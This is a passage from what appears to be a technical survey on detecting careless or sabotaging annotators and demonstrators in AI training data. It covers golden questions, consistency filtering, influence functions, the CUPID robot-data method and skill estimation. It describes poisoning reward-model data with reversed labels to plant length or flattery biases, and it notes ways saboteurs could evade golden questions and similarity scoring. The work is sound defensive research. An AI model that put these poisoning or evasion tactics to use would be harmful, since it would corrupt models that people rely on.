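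With $K$ possible answers, the method needs more than $K^2$ honest annotators, so at least five for two answers and ten for three. In principle it could find five honest people among 100, if the analyst already trusts one of them and the adversaries have not seen the honest answers. Without a trusted annotator, it needs an honest majority. Traganitis and Giannakis keep the suspects' labels but merge them into a single vote.

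### Preferences with only one judgement each

All of these methods need several people to have judged the same items, or at least a densely connected set of ratings. Developers who collect preference data often have only one judgement for each pair of answers, because a second judgement costs as much as a judgement on a new pair. They then have no overlapping judgements to compare.

Checking a sample against an expert is the obvious alternative, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show how little each check reveals when people legitimately disagree. In their model, an annotator considers a comparison carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability

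$$\frac{1 + \bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of $4(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)$ over all comparisons. Here $p$ is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ is the same probability for the expert.

If both probabilities are always 0.7, $\bar c$ is 0.16. A perfectly careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58 per cent of the time, and one who tosses a coin agrees 50 per cent of the time. An annotator who is careful on four comparisons out of five agrees 56.4 per cent of the time, and distinguishing this annotator from a perfectly careful one takes about 7,500 checks at the error rates used earlier for cooks. Even an ideal test, given every true preference probability, would need between 100 and 500 checks per annotator on three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined. If an annotator produces 1,000 judgements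 a week, the expert would have to repeat much of the work.

One proposal is to give annotators some comparisons twice and check whether their choices match. If an annotator is careful on a fraction $\eta$ of comparisons, and careful annotators re-guess with a small probability $\delta$, the two choices match with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta(1-\delta)/2$. With $\delta = 0.1$, an annotator who is always careful matches 95 per cent of the time, and one who is careful on four out of five comparisons matches 86 per cent of the time. About 65 repeated comparisons are enough to tell them apart.

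This test compares people only with themselves, so it does not penalise a minority view. For the same reason, it is useless against a determined saboteur. If Finn always picked the worse answer, he would be perfectly consistent. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed the test for tired or inexpert annotators and do not assume bad intentions.

### Questions with known answers

A saboteur who answers backwards would fail questions whose answers the developer already knows, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these need nearly indisputable answers and must look like ordinary questions. They find candidates by choosing the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident, and human experts can then remove any doubtful ones. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model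 matched the human choice in more than 90 per cent of its most confident tenth of comparisons.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this on 90 annotators recruited through the platform Prolific. Some test questions were golden questions chosen in this way, while others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". They compared annotators who got every test question right with those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining work was larger when annotators were grouped by the golden questions, so these were better for identifying careful annotators. Explicit instructions are easy to recognise, and an annotator can follow them while ignoring everything else.

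Burke and Klein point out that testing workers with golden questions only at the start misses later changes in their behaviour, and that a few answers may not be typical of a worker. Asking more questions helps with both problems, and Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest between a few tens and about a hundred. But golden questions must have indisputable answers, so even a large number would not catch the kind of "crafty" adversary that Kurve and colleagues defined. Such an adversary would answer them all correctly and mislead only on close comparisons, where nobody can prove that a choice was wrong.

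Developers can also tie pay to the test. The simplest scheme is a base wage plus a bonus for passing. If annotators never changed their behaviour, the chance of misjudging one would fall exponentially as the number of test questions $n$ grew. But annotators who know the pass mark save effort by staying only just above it, where chance decides many results. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the cost to the company of being unable to observe quality directly then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that if pay rises steadily with measured quality, this cost shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and that no other kind of contract can improve on this rate. Going from 100 to 400 questions cuts the cost by a factor of about 2.3 under the bonus scheme and by a factor of 4 under steadily rising pay.

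These results apply to people who want money and dislike effort. A saboteur with other motives would accept losing a bonus to carry out the attack.

### Disagreement is not malice

Many projects still rely on agreement with the majority to find bad annotators. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, had eight workers label each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement was unexpectedly low in two batches, and the researchers found that a few prolific workers had not been reading the posts. They flagged workers as malicious if they matched the majority of the other workers less than 25 per cent of the time, and had others redo their work. The share of labels matching the majority rose from 75 to 87 per cent in one batch and from 71 to 91 per cent in the other.

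In this case the researchers had looked at the work itself, and they were probably right about those workers. But the cutoff alone would be a poor guide. A worker who clicks at random among three options matches the majority about a third of the time and passes. One who always clicks "neither" would match it about 78 per cent of the time, because 78 per cent of the posts had that final label. Higher agreement after filtering doesn't show that the filter worked, because agreement rises whether the people removed were spammers or honest dissenters, as they often were in the tests by Fleisig and colleagues.

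Several methods reduce the damage that filtering does when annotators honestly disagree. Rizoiu and colleagues attributed some disagreement to the posts instead of the eight workers, and discarded any post on which fewer than five agreed. Steinhardt and colleagues' method allows for harsh and lenient raters. Golden questions test annotators only where honest dissent would be rare, and repeated questions compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones instead of with other people's.

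However, even filtering on self-consistency changes whose judgements count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the others. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

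This does not show that the original verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues think many inconsistent ratings come from people with no real opinion, and they favor excluding or down-weighting the worst of these ratings. In PRISM, the other dataset they examined, one annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. But the removed ratings were more permissive, so a filter that seems to be neutral quality control makes the data stricter about harm. Part of the pattern may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

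This kind of filter also can't single out a few bad workers. The typical PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections to their position. They argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, and that ordinary filters therefore wouldn't remove it, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and depends on the content and wording of the prompts. Averaging over many judgements wouldn't cancel the errors either, because they lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a reward model could include a separate reliability parameter for each annotator, much as Dawid and Skene's method does, but argue that a single noise parameter would treat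 someone with no opinion the same as someone whose opinion depends on how the question is put.

Consistency checks also miss people who understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent and still disagree on many items. Clearer instructions would help more than removing either annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

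## Can a trained model's failures be traced to the data that caused them?

The most direct way to test how a contributor's data affects the finished model is to retrain the model without that data and compare the results. Team scores and agreement between annotators can't show this effect. Testing 1,000 contributors this way takes 1,000 extra training runs, and testing every record separately takes far more. Influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the early 1970s, estimate the results of all these runs from a single trained model.

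### From one item to a change in performance

Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ items, where the loss $\ell(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits item $z$. The estimate starts by giving one item, $z_i$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(z_j, \theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_i, \theta)\right]$$

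This is ordinary training when $\epsilon = 0$. If $\epsilon = -1/N$, the item's two terms cancel, so deleting an item is a special case of changing its weight, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains.

The next step is to find how far the parameters move. At $\hat\theta$ the average loss is at its lowest, so its slope is zero. The extra weight adds a slope of $\epsilon \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$, where the gradient $\nabla \ell$ lists how fast the item's loss rises as each parameter increases. The parameters then shift until the average loss has an equal and opposite slope. The Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives, describes how quickly the slope of the average loss changes, so a shift of $\Delta\theta$ creates a slope of about $H\Delta\theta$. Setting the total to zero gives

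$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

Finally, let $f$ be whatever the developer cares about, such as the error on a test set. Multiplying the shift by the slope of $f$, with $\epsilon = -1/N$, gives the estimated change in $f$ when the item is deleted:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

If $f$ is an error, a negative result means that the model would do better without the item.

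For example, a model with one parameter might predict how good an answer is on a scale from 0 to 10. It learns from 100 ratings, with 75 honest raters giving 8 and 25 saboteurs giving 0. If the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and a rating, training settles on the average, which is 6. Here $H$ is 1, and the gradient for a saboteur's rating is $6 - 0 = 6$. Deleting one such rating should therefore raise the prediction by 6/100, or 0.06, which is close to the actual increase of 0.0606.

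Suppose the developer trusts one expert, who rates the answer 8, and measures error as half the squared difference from that rating. The error is 2 and its slope is $6 - 8 = -2$. Deleting one saboteur's rating should change the error by $-2 \times 0.06 = -0.12$, while deleting an honest rating should change it by +0.04. If the expert had rated it 0, the signs would reverse and the honest ratings would look harmful.

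### Why the Hessian is approximated

In a larger model, an item's influence depends largely on the Hessian $H$, which describes the curvature of the average loss. When many items constrain a parameter, the loss curves steeply and one item can barely move the parameter. The same gradient moves it much further when few items constrain it, because the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying the item's gradient by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this difference.

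The main difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model in which training adjusted about 42 million parameters. Its full Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, and inverting it would be harder still. They used an approximation that needs only products between pairs of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds.

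*CUPID* reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection and approximates the Hessian with products of gradients, which avoids second derivatives. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) solves $(H + \lambda I)x = \nabla f$ for $x$ iteratively instead of computing the inverse, and adds a small $\lambda$ so that flat directions don't produce enormous answers. The crudest method, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly.

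The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which large networks rarely do exactly. The scores depend on so many approximations that researchers can't confirm them from the mathematics alone, so they check whether a model improves when they use the scores to select its data.

### Tracing a robot's failures to demonstrations

In *CUPID*, the model is a policy that chooses a robot's actions and learns by behaviour cloning. The quantity $f$ measures how well the robot performs the task. Nobody can differentiate $f$ directly, because success depends on friction, weight and other physics outside the model.

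A standard result from reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the physical world's probabilities for what happens next. Changing the policy's parameters changes only the policy's probabilities, so the slope of performance can be estimated from the robot's actions in a sample of attempts, with successes counted positively and failures negatively.

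The researchers let the trained policy attempt the task $m$ times and set $R(\tau) = 1$ if attempt $\tau$ succeeded and $-1$ if it failed. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{r=1}^{m} R(\tau_r)\, A(\tau_r, \xi)$$

where $A$ is the demonstration's influence on the robot's actions in one attempt:

$$A(\tau, \xi) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(s, a)$$

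The sums run over every situation and action in the attempt and in the demonstration, and $T$ is the number of steps. A positive $A$ means giving the demonstration more weight would make the robot more likely to act as it did in that attempt.

Suppose two demonstrations show how to get a box under a shelf. In one, the operator lifts the box into position, and in the other the operator slides it. The trained robot then makes two attempts, one successful and one not, with these influences:

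| Demonstration | Influence on the successful attempt | Influence on the failed attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1)/2 = 1 |
| Sliding | 1 | 4 | (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 |

The sliding demonstration contributed to the success, but it contributed more to the failure. If the robot had made only the failed attempt, lifting would score −1 and sliding −4, so lifting would still rank higher.

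Both operators got the box under the shelf. Every demonstration in the training data that *CUPID* describes also succeeded, so the recorded outcomes were identical and could not be used to rank the demonstrations. Ranking them required new attempts by the trained policy, so the method needs the recorded actions, the trained model, access to the task itself and some way of judging each attempt.

### Results on robot tasks

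The simulated tests used RoboMimic, a collection of human demonstrations with quality labels, and started from 300 demonstrations for each of three tasks. On Lift, the easiest, the policy succeeded every time even when trained on the poor demonstrations, and about 15 per cent of the data was enough. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered performance. Filtering clearly helped on Transport, which requires two robot arms to work together precisely.

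The researchers compared the influence method with several others. DemInf, which scores demonstrations without any trials, kept demonstrations with higher quality labels, yet policies trained on the data chosen by influence performed as well or better. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to tell situations in successful attempts from those in failed ones, then keeps demonstrations that look like the successes. A simpler method measures how closely each demonstration resembles the successful attempts. These last two methods worked poorly when successes and failures passed through similar situations. The best simulated results came from combining the influence score with a second score that penalises erratic influence values. In three of five cases, this combination beat choosing demonstrations by their true quality labels.

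On a real robot arm, the box task had 120 demonstrations, of which 80 slid the box and 40 picked it up first. For the test, the researchers made sliding unreliable by changing the distribution of weight inside the box, which the robot could not see. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time, even though sliding had worked for the operators who demonstrated it. Policies retrained on data chosen using influence scores succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of attempts. Demo-SCORE could not be used because it needs some successes to learn from.

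In the bookshelf task, the robot had to pull out a book horizontally if it stood alone, or vertically if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull, so the policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, and the upper book often fell. Filtering by influence removed many of the demonstrations that caused this false association and raised success from 11 of 25 attempts (44 per cent) to 21 of 25 (84 per cent), a rise of a little over three standard errors. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

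The researchers calculated the scores from 100 attempts at each simulated task and 25 at each real one. The rankings settled after 25 to 50 attempts on Lift and Square and after 50 to 100 on Transport. The method needs few attempts because it only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, not measure either precisely. The calculation takes about as much compute as training the policy. But data chosen with a small policy also improved $\pi_0$, a much larger general-purpose robot model, so developers may be able to use a small model to choose data for a large one.

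### Trusted demonstrations instead of trials

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the trials with a small set $V$ of demonstrations that the developer trusts. They leave out the Hessian and score each recorded action by gradient similarity:

$$q(s,a) = \max_{(s',a') \in V} \; g(s',a')^\top g(s,a)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the action's log-probability, scaled to length 1. The method takes the maximum because a trusted example of gripping is little help in judging a reaching movement. It then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages.

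In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations of putting a can in a bin, 99.4 per cent of the recorded steps the method kept came from successes. A policy trained on them succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best alternative tested. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, 83.6 per cent of the kept steps came from successes, and the policy succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best alternative.

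These results are for an easier problem than the one in *CUPID*. The training data included failures, so a developer who had recorded the outcomes could have removed every failure without calculating influence. Lee and colleagues also set the number of demonstrations to keep equal to the true number of successes. In the can task, they cut the reaching phase from the trusted examples because successes and failures shared it. To do this, they had to know where the failures differed from the successes.

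In another of their experiments, the training data contained no failures. It showed a robot moving peaches, mangoes, snacks and gum, while the trusted examples showed it moving bananas. Training on the better-scoring half of the data gave a success rate of 93.3 per cent with bananas, well above the rate from training on all of it.

Lee and colleagues say that summing influence over every trusted moment, as *CUPID* in effect does when all its trials succeed, makes the scores unstable. In their banana test, taking the maximum did better than averaging. But the maximum gives an action full credit for resembling a single trusted moment, so a contributor who can guess the trusted examples could exploit it.

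The method can also use the outcomes of a robot's trials. In a cabinet-opening task, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts. The researchers scored a demonstration higher if it resembled the successes and lower if it resembled the failures. They kept 100 of the 150 demonstrations, and the policy retrained on those did better than one trained on all of them.

### Why preference data needs a trusted set

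Developers can test a robot by running trials, but they measure a reward model by how well it agrees with human choices, which may themselves be sabotaged. If a saboteur also labelled some of the test comparisons, each backwards label would reverse that comparison's gradient and make similar sabotage in the training data look helpful. The developer therefore needs a validation set, a separate group of comparisons labelled by people they trust.

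Min and colleagues planted two kinds of bias in sets of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For one, they reversed labels to favor the longer answer, and for the other, to favor the more flattering answer. The trusted set for length had 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter answer was preferred, and the trusted set for flattery had 171 in which the less flattering answer was preferred.

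| | Length bias | Flattery bias |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels reversed | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Chance that influence ranks a reversed label as more suspect than an unreversed one | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| The same chance for the best other scoring method | 61.6% | 58.5% |

An uninformative score would give 50 per cent in the last two rows. Influence also did better than asking GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general language models released in 2024, to choose the more helpful answer.

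The scores are still too weak to prove that a contributor is at fault. To catch 80 per cent of the labels reversed for length, a developer would also have to flag about a third of the unreversed ones. Because unreversed labels are much more common, only about one in seven flagged labels would be a reversed one. The scores are more useful for choosing which labels people should check. When reviewers examined the 100 most suspect labels in the original data, before any were reversed, they judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. They judged another 38 of the suspect labels to be correct and the rest to be ties.

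The results depend heavily on the trusted set. About 50 comparisons could be enough, but drawing them from a different dataset lowered the accuracy for length bias from 80.0 to 62.0 per cent. The researchers also knew which bias they had planted and built each set to expose it. Every trusted label in the length test favored the shorter answer, so an annotator who rightly preferred a fuller answer could also look suspect. A developer who doesn't know what form the sabotage takes couldn't design such a set, and a general validation set worked less well.

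Min and colleagues also used influence scores to correct an annotator instead of removing their data. In a simulation, an expert labelled 432 comparisons and a non-expert labelled 8,218. The two gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and length. They used the scores to estimate better weights for the non-expert, which raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 per cent. This could help an unskilled annotator, but a saboteur would have no reason to accept the correction.

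Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested influence without a specially designed trusted set. They used about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries, drew 100 validation pairs at random from held-out data, and retrained a small reward model after removing the lowest-ranked training examples. The largest gain was 1.5 percentage points, from removing 10 per cent of the examples. That is about one standard error with 1,000 test comparisons. The random validation pairs may contain wrong labels, and the model's input did not include the posts being summarised, which would make a summary's accuracy hard to judge.

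Gradient similarity was better than influence at identifying helpful comparisons. Removing the 30 per cent of comparisons that gradient similarity rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30 per cent that influence rated most helpful left it at about 56 per cent. For harmful comparisons, removal by gradient similarity did no better than random removal.

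They suggest this is because helpful examples teach the model something new, where the loss is fairly flat and the Hessian makes little difference. A harmful label contradicts what the model has learned from many other examples, and without the Hessian the method cannot measure how surprising that contradiction is. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that the two methods largely agreed on which examples were worst. Lee and colleagues also identified failed demonstrations well without a Hessian, so the result may not apply outside this dataset.

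### From items to contributors

A developer can score a contributor by adding up the scores of all the items they supplied. The basic formula estimates the effect of deleting a group of items as the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. The actual effect of retraining without the group differs from this sum, because deleting many items changes the model enough to alter the effect of deleting the others.

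In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether summing the estimated influences of individual training items predicts the effect of removing them as a group. For each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training items, and retrained a simple classifier without each group. The sums ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but often got the size of the effect badly wrong. They also constructed cases in which the sums fail, so good rankings are not guaranteed.

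For the model that learned from 100 ratings, adding up the estimated effects of single ratings underestimates the saboteurs' effect on the prediction and overestimates their effect on the error. Deleting one of the 25 saboteurs' ratings raises the prediction by an estimated 0.06, which adds up to 1.5 for all 25. Deleting all 25 together raises it by 2, from 6 to 8, because each remaining rating counts for more as the others are removed. The estimated changes in the error add up to $25 \times (-0.12) = -3$, which is impossible because the error is only 2 and cannot fall below zero. Koh and colleagues found that sums usually underestimate a group's effect, but not reliably when deleting the group reduces the test error, which is the case that matters to a developer looking for saboteurs.

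Heo and colleagues add a correction for each pair of items in the group $S$:

$$\frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j, \qquad u_i = H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$, the quantity the developer cares about. In the example, the correction is 1.125, which brings the estimate from −3 to −1.875, close to the true change of −2. The term for a pair is positive when the two items push the model in similar directions, so that removing both helps less than the sum suggests. On six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected scores ranked groups more like actual retraining did.

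Overlap also affects the choice of robot data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TUCO* that *CUPID* ranks each demonstration separately, so it can choose many near-copies of one useful demonstration. Their method uses each demonstration's influence on each individual trial to favor demonstrations that add something to those already chosen. They used it to choose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to supplement ten real ones. Average success on three real tasks was 85.8 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for *CUPID* and 25.8 per cent for random selection. On Square, the task where earlier filtering had not helped, training on the half of the data selected by their method worked better than training on all of it.

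If two saboteurs supply the same harmful records, deleting one person's records may have little effect because the other's remain. Koh and colleagues describe the same possibility for any cluster of similar items. The Shapley value is less likely to miss the harm because it also counts groups that contain only one of the two saboteurs, whereas influence estimates the effect of removing one person's records while keeping everyone else's.

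A developer must also choose between a contributor's total influence and their average influence per example. The total estimates the effect of removing all of that person's data, so an annotator with 5,000 slightly unhelpful labels may have a worse total than one who reversed all 20 of theirs. The average would rank the second annotator as worse, so it is more useful for finding sabotage. In a language task where crowdworkers wrote the training examples, Koh and colleagues found that a worker's total influence was unrelated to how many examples they had contributed.

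Those crowdworkers included no known saboteurs, and Min and colleagues did not assign their reversed labels to particular annotators, so neither experiment measures how well influence identifies hostile people. Averaging each annotator's scores should help if the errors in the scores are independent. If scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, and a reversed label ranks as more suspect than a correct one 80 per cent of the time, the average scores of the two kinds of label differ by 1.2 standard deviations. For someone who reverses all of 20 labels, the gap grows to more than five standard deviations of the average, enough to distinguish that person from almost any honest annotator. A saboteur who reverses one label in ten would have to supply about 2,000 labels to produce as clear a gap.

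## What does looking at behaviour add to outcomes?

If two cooks play only one game, and play it together, an analyst cannot tell from the outcome which of them played better. A recording of the game might make this clear, if it shows one cook carrying onions while the other stands in front of the counter. Judging recordings automatically requires a standard of good conduct. Researchers have derived such standards from the demonstrators as a group, from a language model, from the statistics of typical recordings, and from experts who studied failed attempts.

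### Estimating skill along with the policy

Demonstrators can serve as a check on one another, much as annotators do in Dawid and Skene's method. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to recorded actions. Its method, ILEED, learns a policy and each demonstrator's skill at the same time. It requires a record of who made each recording, but uses no scores.

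Demonstrator $i$ has a skill between 0 and 1 in each situation $s$:

$$\rho_i(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(s)\cdot\omega_i}}$$

The numbers in $f(s)$ describe which abilities the situation calls for, and those in $\omega_i$ describe how strong the demonstrator is in each. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and there are $K$ possible actions, the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability

$$\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{K}$$

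A person's skill is the probability that they follow the best policy at each move; otherwise they pick a move at random. If there are six possible moves and the best is to step away from the counter, a cook with a skill of 0.7 steps away $0.7 + 0.3/6 = 75$ per cent of the time.

Training jointly fits the policy and each demonstrator's skill to make all the recorded actions as probable as possible. When a demonstrator's estimated skill is near zero, their actions have almost no effect on the learned policy. If every demonstrator's skill is 1, the method is the same as ordinary behaviour cloning.

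The model assumes that each demonstrator behaves consistently and that all of them are attempting the same best policy, with random errors. Even then, more than one combination of policy and skill may fit the data. If everyone goes left 80 per cent of the time when there are two options, the best policy may be to go left always, with everyone having a skill of 0.6, or it may be an 80–20 mixture that everyone follows perfectly. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the right policy can be recovered if $f$ is known and different situations call for sufficiently overlapping abilities.

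ILEED outperformed the other methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average and by up to 60 per cent. It helped most when nearly all the demonstrators were incompetent. In one simulated task, only one of ten demonstrators knew how to avoid obstacles, and the other nine moved almost at random. Behaviour cloning earned a reward of 0.18 and ILEED 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. With demonstrations from people operating a simulated robot arm, the average success rate over seven mixtures of data rose only from 61.6 to 66.4 per cent. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by strength from their endgame moves.

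Estimating skill separately for each situation helped in only one experiment, where three demonstrators each mastered one of three consecutive tasks and acted almost randomly in the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and earned 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. In the other experiments, Beliaev and colleagues used one skill number per demonstrator, because letting skill vary by situation did not help.

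The worst contributor this model allows for acts at random, but a saboteur does not. If most cooks step away from the counter and one always blocks it, the best fit gives the blocker a skill near zero, which removes the harm. But ILEED identifies experts by their consistency. If the one consistent demonstrator in the obstacle task had steered into obstacles every time, the same calculation would have rated that saboteur as the expert. As with annotators who answer backwards, the developer has to assume something about who is trustworthy.

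The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) learns a quality score for each action together with each demonstrator's expertise. It then refines the score and the policy using attempts by the trained agent.

### Why this does not carry over to teams

In a team, the best action depends on what the others are doing. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, for example, cooks collide unless they circle in the same direction. If 70 cooks always go clockwise and 30 always go anticlockwise, with six possible moves, the most probable explanation under ILEED is that the 30 have no skill at a given corner, even though they play perfectly well with one another.

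Partners also affect which situations cooks encounter. A cook paired with saboteurs spends much of the game stuck behind them, and may behave differently as a result. An analyst could treat the partner's habits as part of the situation, but would then have far fewer recordings of each situation to compare.

*MisoDICE* labels whole team recordings rather than judging each member separately. GPT-4o first compares pairs of recordings of StarCraft battles, using information such as the units' health and positions. Because these judgements contain mistakes, a second program fits a reward for each moment to all the comparisons at once. *MisoDICE* then adds up the rewards in each recording and labels the highest-scoring recordings as expert play.

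The second stage learns from all the recordings but gives more weight to moments that resemble expert play. Member $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ maximises

$$\sum w(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}) \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ are the whole team's situation and actions, and $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the member's own. The weight $w$ is the same for every teammate.

The researchers tested MisoDICE on mixtures of 200 expert and 1,000 poor recordings. In one set of five-against-five battles, behaviour cloning on all the recordings scored 9.2, an existing single-agent method applied to each team member separately scored 10.9, and MisoDICE scored 12.4. MisoDICE was best or joint best in all 19 types of battle. Its performance generally peaked when the researchers labelled about 200 recordings as expert. This was the true number, which a developer would not normally know.

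This helps against teams that play badly, but it cannot single out a saboteur because teammates share the same weight. A cutoff on game scores has the same limitation. The language model's knowledge also limits the method. For simulated robot bodies, GPT-4o could not give meaningful comparisons, so the researchers used a rule instead.

### Seven quality metrics put to the test

A simpler approach scores each recording by a formula, without training a policy first. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* tested seven such formulas on a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal. It used a scripted controller to produce good demonstrations, then spoiled 40 per cent of them.

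In one version of the data, the defects were subtle: shaky movements, a tremor, an early cut-off or an unnecessary detour. In the other, the gripper opened and dropped the object while the arm was carrying it.

The audit measures detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a metric gives a randomly chosen sound demonstration a higher quality score than a randomly chosen defective one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the metric ranks every defective demonstration above every sound one.

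The audit also measured the effect of filtering. For each metric, the researcher trained a policy on 150 of the demonstrations that the metric rated highly, then had the policy attempt the task 50 times. The table gives averages over three runs. Dashes mark results the paper does not give.

| Metric | AUROC, subtle defects | AUROC, dropped object | Success, subtle defects | Success, dropped object |
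|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (unusual action statistics) | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbours (unlike any similar recording) | 0.87 | 0.86 | – | 48.0% |
| Alignment with the dataset's typical path | 0.53 | 0.76 | – | 37.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble of action statistics | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56.0% | 32.0% |
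| Entropy (variety of actions) | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| No filtering | | | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Perfect filtering | | | 72.0% | 62.7% |

The isolation forest, which flags recordings that are easy to separate from the rest, detected subtle defects almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the dropped object. The arm drops an object by opening its gripper, an ordinary action that is wrong only because of where the arm is at the time. The two metrics that detected the drop use the arm's path as well as its actions.

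Entropy gave exactly the wrong ranking on subtle defects, because more varied behaviour scores higher and shaking adds variety. Reversing the ranking would detect these defects perfectly, but a developer without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse it.

Nearest neighbours was the only metric that clearly helped with the dropped object. It recovered 12.0 of the 26.7 percentage points lost, or 45 per cent, although the paper's text gives the share as a third. Alignment also detected the defect fairly well, but the policy trained on the data it selected was barely better than one trained on all the data.

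Random errors tend to cancel out when a policy learns from many demonstrations, but the same wrong action repeated at the same moment does not. This is worrying because a saboteur would have every reason to choose the repeated error. However, a record of whether the object reached the goal would presumably have caught most of these drops, since outcomes can expose a mistake even when the movement looks normal.

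The evidence comes from one task in one simple simulator, with one kind of policy and three runs. On subtle defects, success varied between runs by as much as 20 points, so those differences are only suggestive. The researcher also chose the dropped object because its signature shows in the arm's path, so the action-only metrics failed partly because of that choice.

Real beginners' mistakes may be easier to find. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) breaks the path of a robot's hand into frequencies and adds up their power, on the assumption that clumsy movement adds high frequencies. The metric was used to discard half of a set of demonstrations by 15 non-expert users, labelled for quality from 1 to 3. The remaining demonstrations had an average label of 2.67 for one task and 2.64 for another. Perfect filtering would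 give 2.67, and the influence scores of *CUPID* gave 2.53 and 2.50.

It is less clear that the metric measures smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends only on the positions visited and the number of time steps, so shuffling the positions would not change it. The metric may mostly detect slow demonstrations, which are common among beginners. Sojib and colleagues exclude deliberate attempts to fool the learning algorithm, and a saboteur could easily work fast.

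### Finding the decisive error in a log

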